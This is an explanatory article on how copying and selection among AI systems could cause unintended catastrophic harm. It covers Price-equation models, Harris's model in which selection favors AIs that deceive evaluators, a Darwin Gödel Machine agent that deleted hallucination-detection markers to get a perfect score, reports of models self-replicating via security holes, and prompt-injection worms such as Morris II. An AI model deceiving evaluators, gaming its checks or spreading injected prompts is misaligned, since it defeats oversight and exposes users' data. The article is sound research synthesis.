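# Catastrophic risks from unintended replication and selection among AI systems

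## Replication, selection and what makes a harm unintended

People copy AI systems, alter the copies and keep the ones that do well. They do the same with the parts that shape a system's behavior, including its weights (the numbers a model learned in training), its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives it), the notes it stores between tasks and the programs it can call. When copies vary and some versions succeed more than others, the population changes. Biologists call this process evolution by natural selection. Researchers disagree about whether it could lead AI systems to cause large-scale harm that no human or machine intended.

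An imaginary firm sells answers to arithmetic questions. It runs twenty AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools), which share one underlying model and differ only in their system prompts. Customers pay for each answer and seldom check it. The firm pays its supplier for every token, the word fragment that is the unit of a model's output. Whenever an agent runs out of money, the firm replaces it with one that uses a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the best earners. Some prompts happen to discourage the model from writing out its working. Agents with those prompts cost less to run, so the prompts spread. But the model needs the written working to get long multiplications right, and before long the firm has twenty quick, cheap agents that skip the working and are nearly always wrong, although nobody asked for this. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*,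 Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) got much the same outcome from simulated agents that never learned the payment rule.

The idea that machines might evolve is older than the computer. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject, Samuel Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand, and in June 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life" and thought that the progress since then should make people consider the future of the human race. He later developed the idea in "The Book of the Machines", a part of his novel *Erewhon*. In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann described what a machine would need in order to copy itself: a constructor that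 builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier for the blueprint, a controller, and a blueprint of the whole. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains how such a machine could evolve. If an extra module is added to both the machine and its blueprint, every descendant has it. Random damage to the core parts leaves the machine unable to reproduce, but a change to the extra module passes to the offspring and may affect how well they survive. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the general term for such things, "replicator", in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he found "gene" too narrow.

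### Replicators, fitness and selection pressure

Dawkins later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). That definition includes every file on every disk. For AI, it is more useful to define a replicator more narrowly, as anything that people or machines copy and whose own features affect how often they copy it. Examples include a prompt that earns money and a message worded so that readers pass it on.

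A replicator does not have to copy itself. Genes depend on elaborate molecular machinery to copy them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a photocopier that does all the work even though people are interested in the page. In the arithmetic firm, the manager and whatever rewords the prompts do this copying. Dawkins used the word "vehicle" for the thing that a replicator produces and that interacts with the environment on its behalf. The running agent with its bank balance is a vehicle. The agent is gone once it goes bankrupt, but its prompt may survive in a dozen reworded versions.

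In artificial-life research, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reserves "replication" for copying the information and "reproduction" for making a new individual. With AI, replication often happens without reproduction, since a copied weights file does nothing until somebody runs it.

Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes experiments that show why the definition includes the environment. Spiegelman and his colleagues gave RNA molecules the raw materials and the enzyme they needed for copying. The original RNA and a mutant both doubled every 1.0 minutes. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. If both started in equal numbers and grew at those rates for 41 minutes, the mutant would outnumber the original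 by about 1,400 to one. Without the chemical, the same two molecules double at the same rate, so the mutant has no advantage.

The chemical is a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Selection is the resulting change in the make-up of the population. It doesn't depend on merit or intelligence. RNA has no intelligence but still undergoes selection. The silent calculators were the fittest agents in a market that charged by the token, but they would have gone bankrupt in one that fined wrong answers.

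### Lewontin's three conditions in AI

Lewontin boiled natural selection down to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differential propagation: different variants leave different numbers of copies.

These are close to his 1985 wording, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces. In 1970 he defined heredity more strictly, as a correlation between parents and offspring in fitness itself. He also made two points that are important for AI. The mechanism of inheritance makes no difference, so cultural transmission works as well as genes. Selection also doesn't require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use. Cheap and plentiful computing power would therefore not stop selection among AI systems.

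Hendrycks (2023) concluded in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development would meet all of the same conditions. The table shows how five kinds of replicator can meet them.

| Replicator | Variation | Heredity | Differential propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developers train many versions | A copied file matches the original exactly | Users run some models widely; developers retire others |
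| Fine-tuned variants | Users train a published model further on their own data | The variant keeps most of what its parent learned | People build on the variants they like |
| System prompts | Operators, or other models, reword them | Most instructions survive the rewording | Operators reuse prompts that seem to work |
| Agent memories | Each agent stores different notes from its own tasks | An operator loads old notes into a new agent | Operators clone the agents whose notes help |
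| Tool code | Programmers and coding models edit it | An edited program keeps most of its lines | Code that passes its tests goes into more systems |

Selection requires variation, and this condition is easy to meet. Hendrycks points out that companies, armies and private users will customise their agents for different purposes, so one uniform AI is unlikely.

AI systems can pass on their traits through weights, prompts and memories, which differ in how faithfully they are copied. Dawkins listed copy-fidelity among the basic properties of a replicator, along with longevity and fecundity. A weights file can be copied perfectly, so a new variant appears only when somebody retrains the model. Prompts are copied less exactly, and every rewording is a small mutation. Memories have no close counterpart in most of biology, because an agent's notes record what it learned while working and an operator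 can give them all to its successor. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels regard this as one reason to expect fast change. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

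Hendrycks defines heredity even more broadly. He calls it "retention" and counts imitation, and even the reuse of a dataset or training environment for a model that developers train from scratch. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, using simulations to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce. Hendrycks's own examples of Darwinian change include web browsers, where Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology as Chrome. If the definition is broad enough to include browsers, then meeting Lewontin's conditions is weak evidence of danger, because it means only that the population will probably change, not in which direction.

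In the simulated market, every agent ran on the same fixed model and only the prompts evolved. A developer who had tested that model thoroughly and left it unchanged would have missed this evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) make a similar point about regulation in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, arguing that a risk assessment should examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model's own abilities.

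### Copying without selection, selection without self-copying, and both

Writers on this subject often run copying and selection together, and the two need different remedies.

A computer worm is a program that sends copies of itself from machine to machine. If every copy is identical, selection cannot favor some over others, and the ten-thousandth copy behaves exactly like the first, though the worm can still do a lot of damage through numbers alone. AI systems can now self-replicate in a comparable way, meaning that a system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without a person doing the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which language models did this, some of them by exploiting security holes in the host machine. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", which seems right, because the ability to self-replicate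 doesn't determine whether the copies vary or which of them last.

The arithmetic firm is the reverse case. Its agents copy nothing and lack the ability to, but their population evolves because a manager keeps starting new agents from old prompts. Biologists can produce this kind of outside selection in the laboratory. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) reports an experiment with sixty small wells, each holding a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded the thirty mixtures furthest from an even balance, which looks yellow, and used samples from each of the other thirty to fill two new wells. The mixtures could not reproduce as mixtures without the experimenters. After 35 rounds, the wells were still yellow. In a comparison group, where the experimenters chose wells at random, the faster-growing green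 cells had taken over every well. Selection on the mixtures had therefore overridden selection for faster-growing cells within them.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this sort of arrangement a breeder setting, in which people decide which variants to copy and by what standard. In an ecosystem setting, variants spread by their own success without anybody choosing among them, and copying and selection occur together. The standard example is Tierra, a simulated world, safely closed off from other computers, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. "Evolvable AI" is their term for AI systems that can replicate, vary and undergo selection in either setting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, using "domesticated" for the breeder setting and "feral" for the ecosystem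 setting.

These cases call for different remedies. If a worm's copies are identical, one good patch works against all of them. The arithmetic firm could change what it pays for. But when a population copies itself and also varies, every incomplete clean-up selects for the variants that escape it, and those go on to multiply. Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, though Boudry doubts that AI is anywhere near that point.

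Openly published models are harder to classify because thousands of users copy them, alter them and pass them on, with no common standard. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that it is breeding with many breeders, and that medieval farmers produced their crop varieties the same way, through countless, often unconscious decisions. His argument is stronger on who does the copying. But an unconscious breeder gets traits without choosing them, so the presence of human breeders does not show that anybody wanted the result.

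### What "unintended" and "catastrophic" mean

A harm from an AI system is unintended if neither the system nor anyone who builds, runs or copies it wants the harm, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Under this definition, foreseen side effects count as unintended. A firm that knows its cheap agents give wrong answers, but keeps using them because they are profitable, does not aim at the wrong answers, though it may still deserve all the blame. Boudry would object to calling such a case unintended. He compares AI that people breed for engagement to cigarettes that companies designed to be addictive, and says that the harm in both comes from human intentions such as profit-making. By the definition used here, he is right about the addiction, which the companies wanted because it sold cigarettes, but not about the lung disease, which did nothing for sales. In many AI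 cases, too, part of the damage will probably serve somebody's purpose and the rest will be a side effect. Similarly, someone who releases a self-copying agent to rob banks intends the robberies, but not whatever its altered descendants do ten generations later.

A system's harmful behaviour can look purposeful without having a purpose. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke does not plan this; it inherited behaviour that happened to get its ancestors into cattle. Pilgrim and colleagues could rule out planning in their market because the agents had no memory or feedback and did not know what was profitable. Planning will seldom be so easy to rule out outside a laboratory, because a working agent can often guess what its operator rewards.

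Unintended harms differ from those of deliberate power-seeking, in which a system gains resources or influence because it judges, in its own planning, that they are useful to its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up this reasoning as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that Boudry quotes.

Over many rounds, selection might keep the variants that plan to gain power, and Hendrycks expects something like this to happen. The resulting system would seek power deliberately, even though nobody had intended to make a system that did. Such a case is best described as deliberate power-seeking with an unintended origin, because showing that the power-seeking is deliberate takes evidence about what goes on inside the system, while showing that its origin was unintended takes evidence about the history of the population it came from.

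A harm is catastrophic if it affects a whole society or more and people cannot easily undo it. Examples include mass death and a lasting breakdown of the systems that supply food, power or money. Müller and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the possible collapse of human society. They think this would not require a superior mind, and they point to the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a mind. They worry that, because AI systems and people draw on the same resources, an efficient self-copier would eventually divert some that people need to live.

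Extinction is a much higher threshold than catastrophe, and writers disagree partly because they have different thresholds in mind. Boudry expects self-copying AI in the wild to resemble computer viruses, with attackers and defenders trading the advantage for decades and neither winning permanently. He concludes that it would not be the end of the world. He may well be correct, but a single year of that contest in which payment systems and hospitals went down across a continent would still be a catastrophe.

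## How selection changes a population without anyone's intent

The manager of the arithmetic firm intended only to make a profit, but the share of agents that skipped their working rose anyway. In 1970 the theorist George Price published an equation that gives the size of such a rise from one round of copying to the next. It works for any trait we can measure in both parents and their copies.

### The Price equation

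Give each member of a population a number $z$ for the trait and a number $w$ for the copies it leaves, and let a bar over a letter stand for the population's average. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, splits the change in the trait's average into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness plus the average change in transmission. Relative fitness is a member's number of copies divided by the average number. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar w$, is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar w$, is the average difference in the trait between parents and their copies,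 weighted by each parent's number of copies. As Frank points out, this term includes everything the selection term leaves out, even the effects of events such as lightning strikes.

Price meant the equation to cover "selection in general" as well as genes. It has no term for what anyone wants. A manager's judgment and a script that automatically restarts whichever process is cheapest to run both enter the equation through $w$, and if they lead to the same numbers of copies, they change the population in the same way.

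In an invented example, a large firm runs thousands of agents, and each round the corner-cutting ones leave an average of 1.1 copies and the careful ones 1.0. The trait $z$ is 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for a careful agent, so $\bar z$ is the corner-cutters' share. If that share starts at 20%, the average agent leaves $0.2\times1.1+0.8\times1.0=1.02$ copies, and the covariance is $0.22-0.2\times1.02=0.016$. Every copy matches its parent, so the transmission term is zero. The selection term is $0.016/1.02$, or 0.0157, so the share rises to 21.6% after one round.

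The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. If corner-cutters start at 1% of the population, they need about 48 rounds to reach half, because the ratio starts at 1 to 99 and $1.1^{48}$ is about 97. After 24 rounds they make up only 9%, and an inspector who examined ten agents at random would have nearly a 40% chance of finding no corner-cutter.

All of the change here comes from the selection term, but the figure of 48 rounds also depends on assuming that 1.1 and 1.0 stay the same throughout. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, whom Frank quotes, dismiss the equation as equivalent to a tautology that fools people into thinking they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but finds it useful for separating selection from everything else. He thinks any forecast over several rounds needs further assumptions. Those assumptions are the weak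 point for AI, because customers who noticed the wrong answers would take their business elsewhere, and the corner-cutters' advantage could vanish long before round 48.

### Correcting the copies

Now suppose that people at the invented firm find a fraction $m$ of the corner-cutters' copies and turn them into careful agents. This leaves the selection term as it was and changes only the transmission term, because some copies now differ from their parents. When corner-cutters make up 20% of the agents, the transmission term is $-0.2\times1.1\times m/1.02$.

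| Copies corrected ($m$) | Selection term | Transmission term | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.57 points | 0 | 21.6% | 100% |
| 5% | +1.57 points | −1.08 points | 20.5% | 45% |
| 8% | +1.57 points | −1.73 points | 19.8% | 12% |
| 10% | +1.57 points | −2.16 points | 19.4% | 0% |

When corner-cutters are rare, nearly all their competitors are careful agents, which leave 1.0 copies each. Each corner-cutter leaves $1.1(1-m)$ uncorrected copies, so the trait declines only if that number is below 1, which requires $m$ to exceed about 9%. If $m$ is 8%, the correction appears to work at first. The corner-cutters' share falls from 20% but stops at 12%, because they compete less with one another as they become rarer.

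Corner-cutters are harder to keep rare if copying also creates new ones. If one in every hundred copies of a careful agent comes out as a corner-cutter, then correcting even 20% of the corner-cutters' copies leaves them at about 7% of the population. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes a similar balance in biology with the roles reversed, where selection improves a trait while faulty transmission degrades it. At the firm, selection spreads the fault and people correct it during copying, so they have to keep correcting copies for as long as selection favors corner-cutting.

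### Fisher's theorem and the survival of the flattest

One might hope that selection at least makes a population better at something. The statistician Ronald Fisher gave this idea its best-known form in 1930, in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), he regarded it as a biological version of the second law of thermodynamics. To get a version of it from the Price equation, use fitness itself as the trait and assume perfect copying:

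$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

Average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much the members' fitness differs. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall, and it stops rising once every member is equally fit. In the invented firm without corrections, the variance is 0.0016 and average fitness rises from 1.0200 to 1.0216 in one round. It rises even though customers get worse answers, because fitness here counts only copies.

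Fisher's theorem holds exactly only under very restricted assumptions, according to *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), although Fisher considered it exact and general. The main assumption is that selection is the only thing changing the population. The firm breaks this assumption when it corrects 10% of the corner-cutters' copies. Average fitness then falls from 1.0200 to 1.0194, though the customers are better off.

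Copying errors can also lower fitness without human involvement. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) shows in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that the theorem fails once mutation is appreciable. Mutation supplies the variety that selection needs, but most random changes do harm, so if copying introduces many of them, the losses in transmission can match or exceed the gains from selection.

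One consequence is that the fittest design can lose. Imagine fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighboring points are slightly different designs. On a tall, narrow peak, most offspring land on the low ground around it. On a broad hill they land on ground nearly as high as their parents'. Biologists call the hill's victory "survival of the flattest". For a bell-shaped peak, Harris gives the population's long-run growth factor per generation as

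$$\lambda = \frac{f_{\max}}{(1+r)^{d/2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\nu+\sqrt{\nu(\nu+4)}}{2}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak, $d$ is the number of dimensions in which designs vary, and $r$ measures how much mutation reduces growth. The reduction increases with $\nu$, the squared size of a typical mutation divided by the squared width of the peak. In two dimensions, a population on a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation ($\nu=1$) has a growth factor of 0.76. A population on a peak half as tall but ten times as wide ($\nu=0.01$) has a growth factor of 0.90, so it takes over. Harris cites experiments with viruses that support this prediction. In a firm that constantly reworded its prompts, a prompt that was very profitable only in one exact wording would be a tall, narrow peak, and a less profitable prompt that still worked after any rewording would probably outlast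 it.

### Traits that change together

The arithmetic firm selected for low cost, and accuracy fell because skipping the intermediate steps lowered both. When traits are correlated in this way, selection on one also changes the other. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) gave biologists a way to distinguish the direct effects of selection on a trait from the indirect effects of selection on correlated traits.

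Lande and Arnold separated selection within a generation from the evolutionary response to it. If a storm kills the smaller birds in a flock, the average size of the survivors goes up at once, but the next generation will be larger only if size is heritable. They illustrated their method with the survival of bugs and of house sparrows in severe weather.

For several traits at once, the response is

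$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta$$

Here $\beta$ lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with the other traits held constant, and $G$ is a table of how much each trait varies (its variance) and how much each pair varies together (their covariance), counting only variation that offspring inherit. In another invented case, a firm measures two traits of its agents, brevity and error rate. Each has a heritable variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Direct selection on brevity is 0.5, and direct selection on error rate is zero because nobody checks the answers. In one round, brevity rises by 0.5 and error rate rises by $0.6\times0.5=0.3$.

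Suppose customers start to check a few answers, which makes direct selection on errors $-0.2$. Errors still rise, by $0.3-0.2=0.1$, even though each error now loses its agent some business. A firm could therefore penalize mistakes and still end up with more of them. Errors fall only if the penalty exceeds 0.3.

The covariance between errors and fitness, which the Price equation uses, would not show why the error-prone agents multiplied. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain that this covariance gives the total change in a trait but cannot separate direct selection on that trait from selection on a correlated one. The fuller formula can separate them, but only among traits that somebody has measured. A manager who saw the error-prone agents multiply might wrongly conclude that customers liked errors.

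Correlations between traits can also disappear. If the firm gave its agents a calculator, shorter answers would no longer be less accurate, the covariance would drop to about zero, and selecting for brevity would not harm the customers. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how strongly useful and harmful traits are correlated in real AI systems.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

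In all the cases so far, copies closely resemble their parents. An AI that designed its own successor might change nearly everything in one generation, which would put the population very far from the conditions of Fisher's theorem. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of designs.

Each point on the tree is a program, and branches lead from it to the programs it might design. Each branch has a probability. The branches only lead forward because Harris treats a return to an earlier program as practically impossible, given how many possible programs there are. The number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

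In the model, a program's fitness is the computing power that people allot to its descendants, perhaps based on test scores or their own impressions. People decide which designs run but don't control which designs a program proposes, so they are like breeders whose animals design their own offspring. In each generation, the model multiplies each program's population by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to the probabilities on the branches leading to them.

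This setup alone does not guarantee progress. Suppose a tree has a single branch, so that every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, and average fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. This tree is deliberately odd, but Harris adds that a temporary loss of fitness could also be a necessary step towards later success.

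Because immediate fitness is a poor guide to the future, Harris defines a lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of everything descended from a program:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, before any adjustment for limited computing power. Suppose lineage A triples in its first generation and then stays level, while lineage B stays level in its first generation and then grows by 20% in every later one. A has an exponent of 1 and B has an exponent of 1.2. B overtakes A in the eighth generation, and A's share then shrinks towards zero, so anyone who ranked the two programs by their first results would have picked the wrong one. A descendant's exponent can be equal to or lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's exponent already accounts for the fastest long-run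 growth among its descendants.

Harris then looks for conditions that do make fitness rise. The weaker one, "η-preservation", requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

The stronger condition, "η-locking", requires at least a fraction η of each program's offspring to be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the program and produce only copies of themselves. If fitness also has an upper limit $f^*$, average fitness converges to $f^*$. For any threshold just below $f^*$, locked programs above it multiply by more than the threshold in every generation, and all their offspring stay in the group. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Its members are either below the threshold or unlocked programs above it, and at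 least a fraction η of the unlocked programs' offspring join the locked group. The locked programs above the threshold therefore take over, however close to $f^*$ the threshold is. Without an upper limit on fitness, the result fails, and programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

Most of Harris's concern about alignment comes from one application of this theorem. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. A program can have any amount of either, and it passes on the two independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values. The programs need no intention to deceive. Harris considers it unhelpful to ascribe intentions to them here, since a program's successors follow mechanically from its code.

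The proof is short, and its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If a sum reaches its maximum and its parts can vary separately, each part must be at its maximum too. Real deception might use up effort that would otherwise go into the work, or people might catch the worst deceivers and cut them off. Either would break the assumptions, and selection could then favor moderate deception or very little. A narrower claim still holds, that selection favors deception when fooling an evaluator brings a system more computing power. This is why Harris would rather have objective tests than human impressions determine which systems reproduce.

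Harris also examines how a program's fitness relates to its usefulness to people. If expected usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and there is a limit to the harm a program can do, average usefulness settles at the level that corresponds to maximum fitness, whether that level is good or bad. If one bad program can do unlimited harm, convergence to maximum fitness doesn't protect against catastrophe, because even a shrinking share of failures may include one that causes it.

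He calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically, and they cannot adjust their designs in response to what people or other programs do. They also cannot merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems, which programmers do routinely. The model also assumes that people keep control of the computing power.

### Learning, search and the wrong target

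The speed of such changes depends on how variants arise. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, draft of November 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian adaptation, inherited behavior stays fixed and the better-adapted lineage slowly outgrows the other. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed adaptation, an agent also generates several variants of itself in each generation and builds on the one an evaluator rates best.

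A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), explains the underlying model, in which each copy of an agent either completes a task or observes a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and copies that chose the other leave no offspring. Suppose it rewards the task 80% of the time. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of a reward, but if all copies do so, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although a copy that chooses at random in these proportions gets a reward only 68% of the time. Selection can therefore favor a policy that would be a mistake for any one copy. In a training environment that rewards only the task, however, every copy that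 observes the rule slows the lineage's growth, so selection removes behavior that the agents will need after deployment.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change in which the best share for one action moved from 40% to 60%. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already behaved in the new way. They counted the generations the population took to eliminate 99% of its initial shortfall in growth. Darwinian adaptation took about 145 generations, most of which the rare lineage spent becoming common. Lamarckian adaptation took 22 generations when learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. Agent-directed adaptation took 6.2 with a single variant and 3.9 with ten.

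The order depends on how well the agents learn. When learning closed only a hundredth of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations, longer than the Darwinian one. Learning made the two lineages more alike, which weakened selection between them, and it was too slow to make up for that. The model assumes that every attempt at learning or search goes in the right direction, so it is no surprise that both help. We can learn little about real AI systems from the exact figures, though they do suggest that the slow pace of biological evolution is a poor guide to how fast such systems could change.

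Lo and Zhao show that when an evaluator has the wrong target, the agent approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance improves throughout. Generating more variants only speeds this up. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, in which one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

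In the model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage, because real outcomes decide who reproduces and a lineage with the right behavior is still there to take over. The repair is slowest when the error is small. If the right share is 60% and the evaluator aims for 55%, the paper's formula gives a long-run rate of repair about one-sixteenth of the Darwinian rate in the simulation. An AI developer could easily lose even this slow repair by also using the faulty evaluation to decide which agents to copy, because the lineage with the right behavior would then get the lower score and disappear.

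## Harm from copying alone

Enough identical copies of an AI system can overload the machines they run on or repeat one fault in thousands of places. This harm doesn't require the system to have a goal, and it doesn't involve selection, because identical copies have no differences to select between. It depends on how fast the copies multiply and how soon people remove them.

### The reproduction number

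Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people whom one sick person infects. For software, R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it:

$$R = \text{copies made per day} \times \text{days before removal}$$

A faulty AI agent might sometimes start another copy of itself to help with its work. If each copy makes 0.3 more a day on average and runs for five days before an administrator shuts it down, it makes an average of $R = 0.3\times5=1.5$ copies in total. Each generation is then 50% larger than the last, and after ten rounds of copying there are about 58 times as many copies as at the start. If administrators shut down copies of the same agent after three days instead, R is $0.3\times3=0.9$, and each generation is a tenth smaller than the last, until none are left.

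An outbreak can do harm before it dies out. When R is below 1, one original copy leads on average to $1/(1-R)$ copies in total, counting itself, which is ten if R is 0.9 and two if R is 0.5. An outbreak can also die out by chance when R is above 1. If every copy runs for exactly five days and makes new ones at random times, the descendants of a single copy with an R of 1.5 have about a 42% chance of dying out. Two escapes that both died out would be poor evidence that R is below 1, since this would happen about one time in six even if R were 1.5.

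Growth also slows as copies run out of new machines. If people protect a fraction $p$ of all machines and the copies try machines at random, R falls to $R(1-p)$. Protecting a third of the machines stops a program with an R of 1.5, but stopping one with an R of 10 requires protecting 90%. The calculation assumes that one kind of protection works against every copy, as it does for an ordinary computer worm.

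Such worms have still done enormous damage where people were slow to install the protection. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Attackers released these two worms deliberately, but the first worm to disrupt the internet on a large scale did so by accident.

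### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the internet. According to *United States v. Morris*, the 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely, take up little computing time and attract no attention.

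Several copies of the worm on one machine would have slowed the machine and exposed the worm, so the program first checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris realized that administrators could keep the worm out by making their machines always report that they had a copy, so he programmed it to install another one every seventh time it got that answer.

Morris badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine. If worms contact an infected machine 70 times, it ends up with ten extra copies, and each of those goes on to contact other machines, many of them already infected. He had expected restarts to clear the copies, since people typically shut their computers down every week or two, but new copies arrived far faster. Machines across the United States crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend at Harvard then sent an anonymous message explaining how to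 stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, recalls in *The Submarine* (2005) that somebody got this number by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

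The damage was unintended in the sense used here. Morris wanted the worm to spread, but the crashes defeated his purpose. Selection played no part, because the copies were all alike. The damage came from a single rule he had added to make the worm harder to stop.

### Text that spreads between AI agents

A language model reads both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may follow something in an email or a web page that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A self-spreading prompt is an injected instruction that replicates by getting the model to copy it into its own output, where another model will read it.

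In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a self-copying prompt named Morris II. They tested it on email assistants that they had set up themselves, which looked up old messages before drafting a reply. Once an assistant had stored a message containing the prompt, it could later retrieve the message and send the prompt to the next assistant, along with private information about its own user. They also built a detector, which caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages.

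Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari found in *Prompt Infection* (2024) that such prompts also spread through teams of agents that did not share all their messages. In a simulated town of up to fifty agents, the number of infected agents grew nearly exponentially at first, then leveled off as uninfected agents ran out. Once infected, stronger models carried out the harmful instructions more effectively, so they were not automatically safer.

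The largest simulation is *Agent Smith* (2024), in which Xiangming Gu and colleagues paired a million agents at random for repeated rounds of chat. The agents could read images, and the researchers placed one specially altered image in one agent's memory. After about thirty rounds, nearly all the agents were infected and gave harmful answers.

Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an outbreak must fail, and their condition is a version of R. In every chat, one agent asks and the other answers, and the image passes only from the asker to the answerer. Let β be the chance that an infected asker infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in any one round. An infected agent does the asking in half of its chats, so it causes β/2 infections per round while uninfected partners are plentiful, and it stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. This gives

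$$R=\frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

and the infection dies out if β is no greater than 2γ. If the image succeeds 80% of the time, for example, at least 40% of the infected agents have to recover in every round. The paper leaves open how to build a defense that achieves this.

The speed of the outbreak depended on all the agents running the same model, because the researchers had tailored the image to that model. The outbreak would probably have spread more slowly among agents running different models. But companies commonly run many agents on one model, so this assumption is less artificial than the random pairing.

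Outside the laboratory, there is much more evidence of the conditions for such outbreaks than of the outbreaks themselves. In 2025, the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text in one project file could lead AI coding assistants to copy that text into others. In early 2026, researchers at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory examined Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another, and found prompt injections in 506 posts, 2.6% of their sample. An injection can be harmful without including an instruction to copy it, so this figure is little help in estimating R. The best-known worm to hit programmers in 2025, Shai-Hulud, consisted of ordinary code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 software packages.

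### Personas that users repost

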